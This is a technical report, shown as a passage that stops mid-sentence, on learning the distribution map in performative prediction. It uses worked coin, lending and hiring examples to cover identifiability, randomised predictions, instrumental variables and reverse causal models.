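# Learning the distribution map in performative prediction: reverse causal models and inference from deployed-model data

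## What a distribution map is and why it must be estimated

Performative prediction is the area of machine learning that studies predictions that change what they predict. A navigation app that forecasts a clear road sends drivers onto that road and congests it. A video site that predicts a viewer will like a clip puts it at the top of the page, where the viewer is more likely to click on it. In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this problem ruled out economic forecasting altogether, because a forecast with enough authority would move the economy. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, partly answered him in 1954 by showing that if the outcome depends continuously on the published forecast, at least one forecast comes true after publication. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the modern theory back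 to that exchange.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) extended the problem to trained models in the original *Performative Prediction* paper. One of their examples is a bank that predicts which loan applicants will default and charges the risky-looking ones a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so some applicants default who would have repaid at a lower rate. Bracale, Maity and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction*, add that applicants can also change their profiles to look safer before the bank makes a decision. In both cases, next year's loan records depend on this year's model.

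The distribution map is the function that describes this dependence. Write θ for the parameters that fix a model, and z for one data record, usually a person's features x together with an outcome y. Then D(θ) is the probability distribution of z once the bank has deployed θ and people have reacted to it. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss of model θ on record z, the performative risk of θ is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

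PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z ~ D(θ).

The parameter θ appears here in both the loss and the distribution, and all the difficulty comes from its effect on the distribution. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data its deployment produces, so an analyst at the bank who refits it on last year's loans gets the same model back. Neither property implies the other.

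The definition also leaves out history, outside influences and time. It assumes that the same model produces the same distribution whenever the bank deploys it, and that nothing except the model changes the data. D(θ) describes the world after it has settled, but not how long settling takes. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) reckon that it takes hours for traffic and possibly years for borrowers.

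### A coin that responds to its forecast

A coin is enough to show why the map matters. In an example from Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, a forecaster announces a number θ between 0 and 1, and the coin then lands 1 with a probability that depends on θ. Take that probability to be p = 0.5 + 0.3θ, a straight line. (Lin and Zrnic are mostly interested in what happens when the true response is not the line the forecaster assumed, which is a matter for a later section.) The loss is the squared error (z − θ)², and its expected value is

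p(1 − p) + (p − θ)².

The first term is the coin's own noise and the second is the forecaster's miss.

Suppose the forecaster starts at θ = 0 and retrains after every round. The coin first lands 1 with probability 0.5, so the next forecast is 0.5. That forecast raises the probability to 0.65, and the forecasts that follow are 0.65, 0.695 and 0.7085. They converge to the solution of θ = 0.5 + 0.3θ, which is about 0.714. There the forecast matches the probability, so the miss is zero and the risk is all noise, 0.714 × 0.286 = 0.204. This is the self-consistent forecast whose existence Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved.

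It is not the best forecast. Putting p = 0.5 + 0.3θ into the expected loss gives

PR(θ) = 0.5 − 0.7θ + 0.4θ²,

which is lowest at θ = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875, where the risk is 0.194. The coin then lands 1 with probability 0.7625, so the optimal forecast overshoots by about 0.11. The overshoot pays because it pushes the coin further from even, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. The noise falls from 0.204 to 0.181 while the miss adds only 0.013.

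The saving of 0.010 is only about five per cent. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models and optima lie near each other when the loss is strongly convex (curved upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount) and the distribution changes only slightly when the model does. The gap widens when the distribution responds more strongly. If the slope is 0.4 instead of 0.3, retraining settles at 0.833 with a risk of 0.139, while the best forecast is 1, with a risk of 0.1.

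Suppose a forecaster has settled at 0.714 and is considering 0.875. On the data already collected, the forecast 0.875 has an expected loss of 0.230, worse than the current 0.204, but once deployed it would have a loss of 0.194. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into the new model's loss on the current distribution and the change in that loss when the distribution itself moves, here −0.036. Lowering the first part is ordinary learning, and they call the second part steering. Data from the current deployment can be used to estimate only the first part.

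Calculus puts the missing piece in one symbol. The derivative of the performative risk is

2(θ − p) + (1 − 2θ)p′,

where p′ is the rate at which the coin's probability changes with the forecast. At the stable forecast the first term is zero. Whether to move, and in which direction, therefore depends wholly on p′, and no number of coin flips under the forecast 0.714 gives any information about p′. The three coins below behave identically as long as the forecaster stays there.

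| Probability of a 1 | Probability when the forecast is 0.714 | Best forecast | Risk of the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.714, whatever the forecast | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.204 |
| 0.5 + 0.3θ | 0.714 | 0.875 | 0.194 |
| 0.929 − 0.3θ | 0.714 | 0.674 | 0.201 |

### One deployment, one point of the map

Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, stress that a learner who deploys θ receives whole records from D(θ), not just a score for θ, and can use them to estimate how any other model would do on that same distribution. The learner can therefore check whether θ is stable by refitting on those records and seeing whether another model does better. The same records can't show whether θ is optimal, because that depends on how every other model would do on the distribution its own deployment would produce, and the learner has seen none of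 those distributions.

There are usually infinitely many other models, and deployments are scarce. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of a large social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Collecting more data per deployment improves the estimates of the map at models already deployed but adds no estimates at new ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that a record of past deployments is tied to one meaning of θ, so it may be of little use to a bank that changes its model's architecture. They also warn that collecting such a record could be very expensive or even unethical, and they know of no work that has built a real-world dataset of this kind.

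Much of the theory starts from the mild assumption that similar models produce similar data. Perdomo and colleagues call a map ε-sensitive if the distance between D(θ) and D(θ′) is at most ε times the distance between θ and θ′. They measure the distance between distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, times how far it moves, when it is moved as efficiently as possible. For a coin flip recorded as 0 or 1, this is the difference between the two probabilities of a 1.

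Suppose the forecaster at 0.714 knows only that the coin's sensitivity is at most 0.3. At a forecast of 0.875, the probability of a 1 must then lie between 0.666 and 0.7625, and the risk between 0.194 and 0.266. These bounds narrow the possible risk, but they don't show whether moving to 0.875 would lower it, because the current risk of 0.204 falls between them. Methods that look for a good model without learning the whole map use bounds of this sort, and they need additional deployments as a result.

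Even this assumption can fail. If a doctor treats every patient whose predicted risk exceeds a cutoff, a tiny change in the model can move a patient's predicted risk across the cutoff and abruptly change their prospects. Farina and Perdomo point out that the map is discontinuous whenever people act on thresholds like this, as they often do in medicine and education.

### Identifiability, and four ways to restrict the map

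The problem with the three coins is one of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind, together with the stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) frames this as a test of whether every function that satisfies the assumptions and matches the true function wherever there are data must also match it everywhere else. If a quantity fails this test, the bank cannot determine it by collecting more records of the same kind.

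For the coin, the answer depends on the assumptions:

- With no assumption about the response, flips under one forecast identify one probability and nothing more.
- If the response is a straight line with unknown height and slope, two different forecasts identify the whole map.
- If the response is a straight line that starts at exactly 0.5, a single forecast other than zero is enough. A probability of 0.714 at θ = 0.714 then forces the slope to be 0.3.

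The data in the last case are the same data that could not tell the three coins in the table apart. The assumption of a line through 0.5 rules out two of them. A finite number of deployments never identifies an unrestricted map over infinitely many models, so every method that estimates the whole map has to restrict it somehow. The methods in this report use four kinds of restriction, sometimes together:

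- The shift may pass through predictions, so that a borrower responds to the score the bank assigns and two models that give everyone the same scores produce the same data.
- It may pass through actions, in which case the model changes how many people train for a job, say, but not what the trained and the untrained look like in the data.
- People may choose by weighing costs against benefits, which turns the unknown response into unknown costs.
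- The map may follow a parametric formula, such as z = z₀ + μθ, where z₀ is a record from before the shift and the learner has only to estimate μ.

Bracale and colleagues combine two of these: in their model the shift passes only through actions, and each person takes the action with the largest benefit minus cost. The restrictions differ greatly in plausibility and in the data they require, but they share a danger. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* that when a learner fits a family of maps and then picks the model that would be best if the fitted map were correct, the guarantee depends on how well the family captures the real response. For example, a forecaster who wrongly assumed that the third coin in the table responds along a line through 0.5 would compute a slope of 0.3, raise the forecast to 0.875, and have a risk of 0.266.

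### Observing a prediction and setting it

In the coin example, the forecaster chooses θ freely and there are no other variables. The bank's predictions depend on its applicants' files, which makes the effect of a prediction harder to estimate. Suppose the bank finds that people it scored at a 30 per cent risk of default defaulted more often than people it scored at 5 per cent. This would be true even if interest rates had no effect on anyone, because the model gave the high scores to people whose finances were already shaky. The comparison therefore does not show how a different score would have affected the same person.

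Causal inference distinguishes observing a prediction from setting it, using notation due to Judea Pearl. E[Y | Ŷ = ŷ] is the average outcome among people who received the prediction ŷ. E[Y | do(Ŷ = ŷ)] is the average outcome if the prediction is set to ŷ for everybody, regardless of what their files contain. The distribution map is itself a "do" quantity. Perdomo and colleagues suggest reading D(θ) as the distribution that results from an intervention that sets the model's parameters to θ. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) adds that their framework has no counterpart for deploying no model at all. A bank can therefore use the map to compare two lending models, but not to compare either one with its situation before it had a model.

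When the shift passes through predictions and leaves features alone, the bank can work with something smaller than the full map. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues take as their target the function

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome for people with features x if the bank sets their prediction to ŷ. This function stays the same when the bank changes models. A bank that knew it could try out a new model on paper, by running the model over its applicants' files and reading off the expected outcome for each file and score. The obstacle is that a bank with a fixed scoring formula never gives two different scores to the same file.

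## What data collected under a deployed model can identify

The problem of the fixed scoring formula is simplest to study when predictions change outcomes but leave people's features alone. Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, call this case outcome performativity. Their example is the early warning systems that American school districts use to predict who will graduate. A student's score affects how much help the school provides, and therefore the student's chance of graduating, but it can't change past test results. Likewise, a bank's score can change whether an applicant defaults, but not the application already submitted.

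If a model also affects people only through the prediction each of them receives, the function M(x, ŷ), the average outcome that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues set out to estimate, provides most of the information in the distribution map. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, M determines the whole map, because the average is the probability of a yes and the distribution of files doesn't change. For other outcomes M gives only averages, but the average loss can be identified under the same conditions as M.

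### The cost of ignoring the prediction

Suppose the bank keeps files and outcomes but no scores, and that outcomes follow y = g(x) + αŷ plus noise. Here g is the direct effect of the features and α is the strength of the prediction's effect. While model f is in use, the best predictor of y from x alone is g(x) + αf(x). The bank then switches to a model f′, and the average outcome becomes g(x) + αf′(x). The old predictor is now off by α(f(x) − f′(x)), so its expected squared error rises by

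α² E[(f(X) − f′(X))²].

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a version of this for other losses. If the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outcome lies between μ and γ, the increase is between μ/2 and γ/2 times the expression above. For squared error the second derivative is exactly 2, so both bounds equal that expression. Their proof assumes that both models are deterministic and that the bank's predictor fits the old data perfectly.

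Given the lower bound, no amount of data from the old deployment can remove the error. With α = 0.5, the squared error rises by 0.01 if scores change by 0.2 and by 0.04 if they change by 0.4. The increase is zero only if predictions have no effect or the new model makes the same predictions as the old one. A bank that retrains until its model hardly changes will therefore see little of this error, however strongly its scores affect its borrowers.

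### One deterministic model is not enough

The natural remedy is to record each prediction and use it as an input, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call predicting from predictions. The bank fits a second model, h(x, ŷ), to the outcomes, and then feeds it the predictions that a new scoring model would make. The score depends only on the file and perhaps some random noise, so among people with identical files there is no hidden reason for scores to differ, and comparing their outcomes is as good as setting their scores. This makes it less of a problem if high scores go to people whose finances are already shaky. However, it is hard to find two people with identical files and different scores.

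Suppose there is one feature, the true rule is y = x + 0.5ŷ, and the deployed model is ŷ = 2x. Every record then satisfies y = 2x. The rule y = 2x, under which predictions have no effect, therefore fits the data exactly. So does y = ŷ, under which the feature has no direct effect. More generally, y = (2 − 2b)x + bŷ fits for every value of b. If the bank now deploys ŷ = x, the true outcome is 1.5x, but the rule y = 2x gives 2x and the rule y = ŷ gives x.

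The deployed model in this example also predicts every outcome exactly, since it predicts 2x and the outcome is 2x. It is performatively stable, and the bank would learn nothing about b no matter how many of these correct predictions it collected.

This problem does not depend on linearity. For any deterministic model f, the function h(x, ŷ) = M(x, f(x)) ignores its second input and still agrees with M on every record the bank could collect under f. But h is wrong when a new model gives someone a different prediction and the change affects their outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that M is not identifiable from data collected under a single deterministic model, provided that predictions have some effect and more than one prediction is possible. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* similarly proves that unlimited records containing only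 features and outcomes from one deployment do not identify the average outcomes under another model or under no model.

### Randomised predictions

If the bank adds noise to its scores, applicants with identical files can receive different scores. Suppose the deployed model is ŷ = 2x + η, where η is random. Among applicants with x = 1, those who receive a prediction of 1.8 have an average outcome of 1.9, and those who receive 2.2 have an average outcome of 2.1. The outcome rises by 0.2 when the prediction rises by 0.4, so the prediction's effect on the outcome is 0.5 per unit. The bank doesn't need to assume a shape for this effect, because it can repeat the comparison at every x and for every pair of predictions.

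This requires overlap, which means that people with the same features must sometimes receive different predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues state the condition relative to the new model that the bank wants to evaluate. For every x, the old model must have been able to make any prediction that the new model might make. Laplace noise, which some organisations already add to their outputs to protect privacy, can take any value, so it provides overlap with any new model. Noise of at most 0.2 in either direction covers only new models whose predictions stay within 0.2 of the old model's. In the example, the bank could then evaluate ŷ = x only for applicants whose x lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

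Random scores would mean random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues doubt that regulators would permit a lender to do this. Firms may also worry about harming users or making their product worse. (Some institutions do randomise, and their results come up in a later section.) Two other sources of randomness sometimes help:

- If predictions matter only through a later decision, such as whether to approve a loan, randomness in that decision is enough.
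- If the features are noisy measurements, such as a test score that stands in for a student's ability, two equally able students may receive different predictions by luck. The analyst then needs to know the structure of the measurement noise.

Kim and Perdomo prove a guarantee for fully randomised data, in which each person received a decision drawn uniformly at random from a finite list and had a yes-or-no outcome recorded. From such data they learn a function p̃(x, ŷ), which they call a performative omnipredictor. For a given loss, the user treats p̃ as the true probability of a yes and picks the decision with the lowest expected loss for each x. The resulting rule is nearly as good as the best rule in a chosen class, and the same p̃ works for many losses. For example, one school could use it to forecast graduation accurately and another to raise the graduation rate.

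The results require no assumptions about how predictions affect outcomes, and p̃ can be much simpler than the true M. The number of records needed grows logarithmically with the number of candidate rules and losses, but polynomially with the number of possible decisions. The guarantee covers the quality of the chosen rule, so p̃ need not be close to M everywhere.

A narrower question is whether predictions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) addresses it for yes-or-no outcomes by intervening during data collection, before a trained model is deployed. According to the paper, most existing methods detect such effects only after deployment, when a bad model may already have done harm.

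Randomising individual predictions can miss effects that pass between people. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues consider a model in which a person's outcome depends on their own prediction with weight α and on the average prediction of their neighbours with weight β. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.3, a new model that raises everybody's prediction by one unit raises outcomes by 0.8, but raising a single person's prediction by one unit raises that person's outcome by only 0.5. Adding independent noise to each person's prediction has the same limitation, because the noise averages out across a large group of neighbours. When neighbours always receive the same prediction, data from an ordinary deployment contain the full effect of 0.8, and the methods below can recover it if their assumptions hold.

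### A deployed model more complex than the direct effect

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also found two ways to identify M from a deterministic model, both of which require assumptions about how outcomes arise. One of them uses the complexity of modern predictive models. If the true rule is still y = x + 0.5ŷ but the deployed model is ŷ = 2x + x², the records follow y = 2x + 0.5x². An analyst who knows that the direct effect of x is linear can fit y = ax + bŷ. The squared term can only have come through the prediction, so b, the effect of the prediction, must be 0.5. Matching the x terms gives a + 2b = 2, so a must be 1.

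The exact assumptions are:

- The outcome is g(x) + αŷ plus noise, with α above zero, so the effects of features and prediction add up separately and the prediction's effect is linear.
- The direct effect g belongs to a known family of functions, and adding or rescaling members of the family never leads outside it.
- The deployed model is not a constant multiple of any function in that family.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call a model that meets the last condition overparameterised. They expect the condition to hold often because machine learning models are commonly more complex than the relationships they describe. The argument extends to a nonlinear effect of the prediction if that effect, written as a function of the features, is linearly independent of the features' direct effect.

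Identification depends on the assumption about g, which can't be tested with the data. The rule y = 2x + 0.5x², with no effect of predictions, fits the same records exactly, and the analyst rules it out only by assuming that g is linear. Small violations of this assumption can also cause large errors. Suppose the deployed model is ŷ = 2x + 0.01x² and the direct effect is x + 0.01x², which is almost indistinguishable from a line when x is between 0 and 1. The records then follow y = 2x + 0.015x². The analyst attributes all of the curvature to the prediction and estimates b = 1.5, three times the true value, and a = −1. For a new model ŷ = x, the analyst would forecast 0.5x, but the true outcome is about 1.5x.

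The method is therefore more credible when the deployed model departs greatly from the assumed family. But a bank trains its model to match outcomes, and a well-trained model tends to pick up whatever curves the direct effect has. The useful complexity is the part unrelated to the direct effect, such as wiggles left over from fitting noise.

### Discrete predictions

The other way to use a deterministic model relies on jumps at its cutoffs, which help with identification even though they make the distribution map discontinuous. Suppose the model flags everyone with x of at least 1 and nobody else. People at 0.999 and 1.001 are nearly the same, but only those at 1.001 are flagged. If average outcomes jump by 1 at the cutoff, the flag must have caused the jump, as long as nothing else changes abruptly there. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

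The jump in outcomes at the cutoff gives the effect of the flag there. To extend this to everybody, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the outcome is g₁(x) + g₂(ŷ) plus noise, with both functions differentiable, that x is continuous, and that the model makes at least two different predictions with positive probability. Among people with the same prediction, any change in average outcomes as x changes must then come from g₁. The bank can estimate the slope of g₁ within each group and get the differences in g₂ from the jumps where the prediction changes. Together these give M for every combination of features and prediction.

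Additivity is again essential. Suppose that average outcomes are x below the cutoff and x + 1 + (x − 1)² above it. Two explanations fit these data exactly:

| | Direct effect of x | Effect of the flag | Outcome at x = 3 without the flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | x below 1, x + (x − 1)² above | 1 for everyone | 7 |
| Not additive | x everywhere | 1 + (x − 1)² | 3 |

Both direct effects are differentiable, including at the cutoff, so a smoothness assumption cannot distinguish between them. An analyst who assumes additivity will choose the first explanation. If the second is true, the analyst's estimate for someone at x = 3 will be off by 4.

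Without additivity, the data still identify the effect near the cutoff, which is 1 under both explanations. This is enough to estimate the effect of small changes to the cutoff. If the bank moves it to 1.1, the people who are no longer flagged lose exactly 1 under the first explanation and between 1 and 1.01 under the second. The complexity argument provides no comparable local estimate when additivity fails, because a smooth deterministic model never gives clearly different predictions to nearly identical people. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend using estimates of this kind for gradual updates close to the deployed model, but distrust them for large jumps.

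### Experiments with Census data

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results on partly simulated data. They took the features of 195,665 Californians from 2018 Census Bureau records and generated the predictions and outcomes themselves. In the main experiments, the outcome was βᵀx + αŷ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, with the coefficients β taken from a regression of real incomes on the features. They fitted the deployed model to real incomes and the new model to randomly shuffled incomes, so that the two would make very different predictions. They then measured how well a separate model, fitted to data collected under the deployed model, predicted outcomes under the new one, with and without ŷ among its inputs. They ran each experiment ten times.

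They began with a case that the theory rules out, a linear, deterministic deployed model with ŷ approximately equal to βᵀx. Including the prediction as an input made extrapolation worse. The records satisfy y = (1 + α)βᵀx and y = (1 + α)ŷ equally well, and the fitted model was (1 + α)ŷ when ŷ was an input and (1 + α)βᵀx when it was not. Under a new model f′, the true average is βᵀx + αf′(x). The first fit is off by f′(x) − βᵀx, however weak the performative effect is, and the second is off by α times that amount. At α = 0.5, including the prediction therefore doubles the systematic error.

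Any one of three changes to the deployed model removed the problem: adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to its predictions, giving it squared and interaction terms, or rounding its predictions to four distinct values. In each case, the second model did as well with ŷ as an input as a model trained directly on data from the new deployment. Without ŷ, its error kept growing with α.

Further experiments varied how far the conditions held, with α fixed at 0.5:

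- *Complexity.* The direct effect was a small neural network with three hidden units. Including the prediction clearly helped once the deployed network had more than three.
- *Noise.* With about 200,000 records, even small amounts of noise in the predictions were enough.
- *Distance.* With 5,000 records, the error and its variance both grew as the new model's predictions moved away from the old ones.

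These tests use data that the experimenters built to fit their assumptions. They show that ordinary supervised learning can find M when the effects are additive, but not whether the effects are additive in a real lender's data.

A further set of tests did break the assumptions. The outcome equaled a yes-or-no prediction with probability p and the person's real label otherwise, and the second model had to be linear. On income, travel-time and credit data, the second model's accuracy stayed close to the benchmark until the new predictions were uncorrelated with the old ones. Including ŷ helped for almost every p, but leaving it out was slightly better when performativity was very weak, because a good prediction is correlated with the outcome even if it doesn't affect the outcome.

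### Using the history of predictions

A fixed formula can give different scores to people with identical current data if it also uses past data. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) studies a platform whose recommendations this week depend on what a viewer watches this week and on last week's recommendations. Two viewers who watch the same things this week can then receive different recommendations because they watched different things earlier. If next week's viewing depends only on this week's viewing and recommendations, comparing what the two watch next week shows the effect of the recommendations, even without randomisation.

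Here the variation comes from outside shocks to viewing, such as a news event or a new trend. Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in two successive periods are enough to identify the average effect of recommendations on viewing. One shock is in general not enough, because each level of viewing may still occur with only one recommendation. They assume that the effects of past viewing and past recommendations add up, and that the platform responds to the shocks strongly enough for them to affect its recommendations. If all the relationships are linear, one shock can be enough, provided the analyst observes a longer history.

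The assumption that only the most recent period matters is meant to preserve overlap. Controlling for a longer history makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer cases to compare. Cheng and colleagues showed this loss of overlap using American avocado sales from 2015 to 2018, with price standing in for the recommendation and demand for viewing, each divided into high and low. When they controlled for one past period of demand, both prices occurred with every history. With five periods, histories that made up 4.6 per cent of the data never occurred with a high price, and with nine periods the figure was 25.9 per cent.

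### Rule changes as instruments

All of this assumes that people's features don't change. When people alter their features to get a better prediction, the question for the bank becomes whether improving a feature makes an applicant a better borrower. A correlation between the feature and the outcome can't settle this, because an unrecorded advantage such as family wealth may raise both.

Harris, Ngo and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression*, answer the question by using changes in the deployed rule. In their example a university scores applicants with a linear rule θ, and applicants respond by studying or taking test preparation courses. An instrument is a variable that shifts a possible cause without affecting the outcome in any other way. The rule qualifies if it meets three conditions:

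- It changes the features.
- It affects outcomes only through the features.
- It is independent of applicants' unobserved backgrounds.

Suppose a model's only feature is school grades, and raising the weight on grades from 1 to 2 raises applicants' average grades by 0.4 and their average university results by 0.2. Suppose also that the new rule doesn't change who applies and affects university results only through school grades. Then each extra point of school grades raises university results by 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 points.

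The general version, two-stage least squares, works on averages in the same way. In the model of Harris and colleagues, a person's features are x = b + EEᵀθ, where b holds the features they would have had without any effort and the matrix E describes how their efforts change their features. The outcome is y = βᵀx + o, where β holds the causal effects and o everything else about the person. The steps are:

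1. Regress the features on the rule. The slope estimates Ω, the average of EEᵀ, which says how strongly features respond to the rule on average.
2. Regress the outcomes on the rule. The slope estimates Ωβ.
3. Multiply the second slope by the inverse of the first to obtain β.

The regressions require at least one more distinct rule than there are features. If the university varies each weight at random with variance σ², the bound on the error in β after T applicants is proportional to 1/(σ²√T). Halving the size of the random changes divides the variance by four, so the university needs sixteen times as many applicants for the same bound.

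Harris and colleagues tested the method on simulated applicants based on the records of 1,000 real students. They set the causal effect of the SAT, an American admissions test, on university grades to zero, and gave disadvantaged applicants lower starting scores and lower university grades. Ordinary regression wrongly found that 100 extra SAT points raised university grades by about 0.05 points. The instrumental variable estimate converged to zero over 5,000 applicants.

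For the bank, the condition most likely to fail is that the rule affects outcomes only through features. If the score sets the interest rate, a new rule changes defaults even among applicants whose files stay the same. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that predicting default conditional on the interest rate could address this, but they consider strategic changes to features harder to fix. The independence condition can also fail, such as when the bank tightens its rule in a recession, when its applicants are already worse off.

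Even when every condition holds, two-stage least squares recovers only β and some averages, not the full distribution map. For example, two populations could each have one feature that starts at zero for everyone, with β equal to 0.5. In the first population, each person's feature rises by θ. In the second, half the people don't respond, and the feature rises by 2θ for the rest. The average response is the same, so the method gives the same estimates for both. If the deployed model has θ = 1, it predicts x, while the outcome is 0.5x. The squared error is then 0.25x², which averages 0.25 in the first population and 0.5 in the second. The records would show the difference in spread, but the method uses only the averages.

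If everyone responds alike, the bank can recover the whole map. It can subtract Ωθ from each person's features to get their original features, subtract βᵀx from the outcome to find o, and then compute the records that any other rule would produce. Harris and colleagues make the same assumption when they calculate the gradient of the risk, which gives the direction in which to change the rule. The calculation also relies on linear rules, linear effects, applicants who know the rule exactly, and effort costs that grow with the square of effort. Determining those costs is a separate problem.

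### What to log

One more record can make up for missing variation in predictions, namely the action that someone took in response. If a score affects default only through the interest rate, then, in the approach of *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, the average outcome under a new model is

E[Y | x, new model] = Σₐ E[Y | x, a] · P(a | x, new model),

where a runs over the possible actions. The first factor comes from old records. The second requires knowing how people would act on the new predictions, but it requires no new outcomes. A hospital could show a doctor the new prediction and record the treatment that doctor would choose, while a colleague who has not seen it decides the patient's actual care.

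The approach fails if an unrecorded factor influences both the action and the outcome, or if the old records lack some combination of features and action that the new model would produce. In a simulation in the same paper, a risk alarm cut the rate of bad outcomes from about 50% to about 3%. A model retrained on data collected under the alarm underestimated the risk and would have undone the gain. This could be detected from the recorded actions before deployment. However, the simulated action always followed the alarm, so the old data contained almost no untreated high-risk cases, and the estimate had to extrapolate a fitted curve to people without direct observations.

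The methods in this section place different demands on a bank's records:

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Features as the model received them | To compare people with the same file, and to recompute predictions later |
| The prediction that the person or decision-maker saw | To separate its effect from the direct effect of the features |
| The outcome | To measure any effect at all |
| The model version, with its dates of use | To use changes of rule as an instrument |
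| Any randomisation, with its probabilities | To check which new models have overlap with the old one |
| The resulting action, such as the interest rate | To use the action in place of variation in predictions |

If the bank didn't save its predictions, it can reconstruct them from the stored features and the right model version, provided the deployed model was deterministic. If the model added noise, the bank can't recover the unsaved predictions. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that standard benchmark datasets rarely include the predictions that were in use when the data were collected.

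## The reverse causal model, in which shifts pass only through people's actions

Recording people's actions is most useful if a deployed model changes the data only by changing which actions people take, as the reverse causal model assumes. Suppose a firm hires by test score, and job seekers respond by deciding whether to train for the job. If training affects scores in the same way under any hiring rule, the only thing the firm doesn't know about next year's applicants is how many of them will have trained. The reverse causal model is named for the direction in which a change spreads from one part of a person's record to the rest. Two older models assume different directions and lead to different distribution maps.

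### Three causal directions

In strategic classification, people change their features and their outcomes stay the same. Spammers reword their messages to get past a filter, but the messages are still spam. In the standard formula, which Kehrenberg and colleagues set out, a person with features x switches to the features x′ that maximise

u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x),

where u is the benefit of showing x′ to the model θ, and c is the cost of changing x to x′. The label y stays as it was. A job seeker who memorises the answers to the firm's test without learning the job fits this description. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) calls such a response gaming, and calls it improvement when the response makes the outcome itself better.

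In causal strategic classification, people still act on their features, but some features cause the outcome, so outcomes can change too. Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, separate these from features that only correlate with the outcome through unrecorded causes. For a borrower, paying off a debt might affect the outcome, while opening a second savings account might only correlate with it.

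*Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep, Sun and Ritov, 2024) reverses the causal direction. People choose their outcome, and their features follow from it. A worker can't choose a test score but can become skilled, and skilled workers tend to score higher. A video maker chooses what to produce, and the platform sees only the resulting likes and comments. Formally, a person with outcome y picks the y′ with the largest expected benefit minus cost, then draws new features from the same distribution that people with outcome y′ had before.

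| | What people change | What changes as a result | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic classification | Features | Nothing else in the record | Each person's outcome |
| Causal strategic classification | Features | Outcomes | How outcomes depend on their causes |
| Reverse causal model | The outcome, or an action | Features | The distribution of features for each outcome or action |

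The last column matters most to a learner because it shows what old data can still be used for. Horowitz and Rosenfeld prove that gaming changes both the distribution of features and the chance of a good outcome given the features, because people who now look alike may have started out different. If a model uses only causal features, and these are independent of the unrecorded causes, only the distribution of features changes, and the chance of a good outcome given the features stays the same. In the reverse causal model, the distribution of features given the outcome stays the same, but the chance of a good outcome given the features changes.

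Assuming the wrong causal direction can reduce accuracy. Horowitz and Rosenfeld tested this on public spam data with simulated responses, making one feature helpful up to a point and harmful beyond it. A method that accounted for changes in people's features but treated outcomes as fixed had an estimated accuracy of 91.2 per cent and an actual accuracy of 84.0 per cent. Their method, which models changes in both features and outcomes, reached 92.7 per cent.

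### The general form

Bracale and colleagues replace the outcome with an action A from a finite list, and assume that

D(θ) = D_A(θ) × D(X, Y | A).

The first factor is the share of people who take each action when the firm deploys θ. The second is the distribution of features and outcomes among people who take a given action, which is the same for every θ. The model of Somerstep and colleagues is the special case in which the action is the outcome. The more general form can also represent gaming, because the actions can include coaching that raises scores without adding skill.

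The performative risk then becomes a weighted sum,

PR(θ) = Σₐ D_a(θ) · E[ℓ(Z; θ) | A = a],

where D_a(θ) is the share of people who take action a, and Z is a record. With enough old records of people who took each action, the firm can compute every expectation in this sum for any θ, including models it has never deployed. Only the shares are missing. With two actions they amount to a single curve, however many features or parameters the model has. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a map of the same form from research on fairness, in which a model changes the proportions of two groups among its users but not what either group looks like.

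### A hiring market

The standard example is the labour market model in Coate and Loury's *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (1993). In a simple version, each worker decides whether to pay for training and become skilled. The firm can't observe skill, but it sees a test score x between 0 and 1. Scores have density 2x among skilled workers and 2(1 − x) among unskilled ones. The firm hires everyone who scores above θ and pays each of them a wage of 1.

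A skilled worker gets a job with probability 1 − θ², and an unskilled worker with probability (1 − θ)². Training therefore raises a worker's expected wage by

(1 − θ²) − (1 − θ)² = 2θ(1 − θ).

A worker trains if the cost is less than 2θ(1 − θ). If costs vary uniformly between 0 and 1 across workers, this is also the share of workers who train, written π(θ). Workers have no incentive to train at either extreme, because the firm hires everyone at θ = 0 and no one at θ = 1.

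Suppose that, after wages, the firm gains 1 from each skilled hire and loses 2 from each unskilled one. Its net gain per applicant, which is the performative risk with the sign reversed, is

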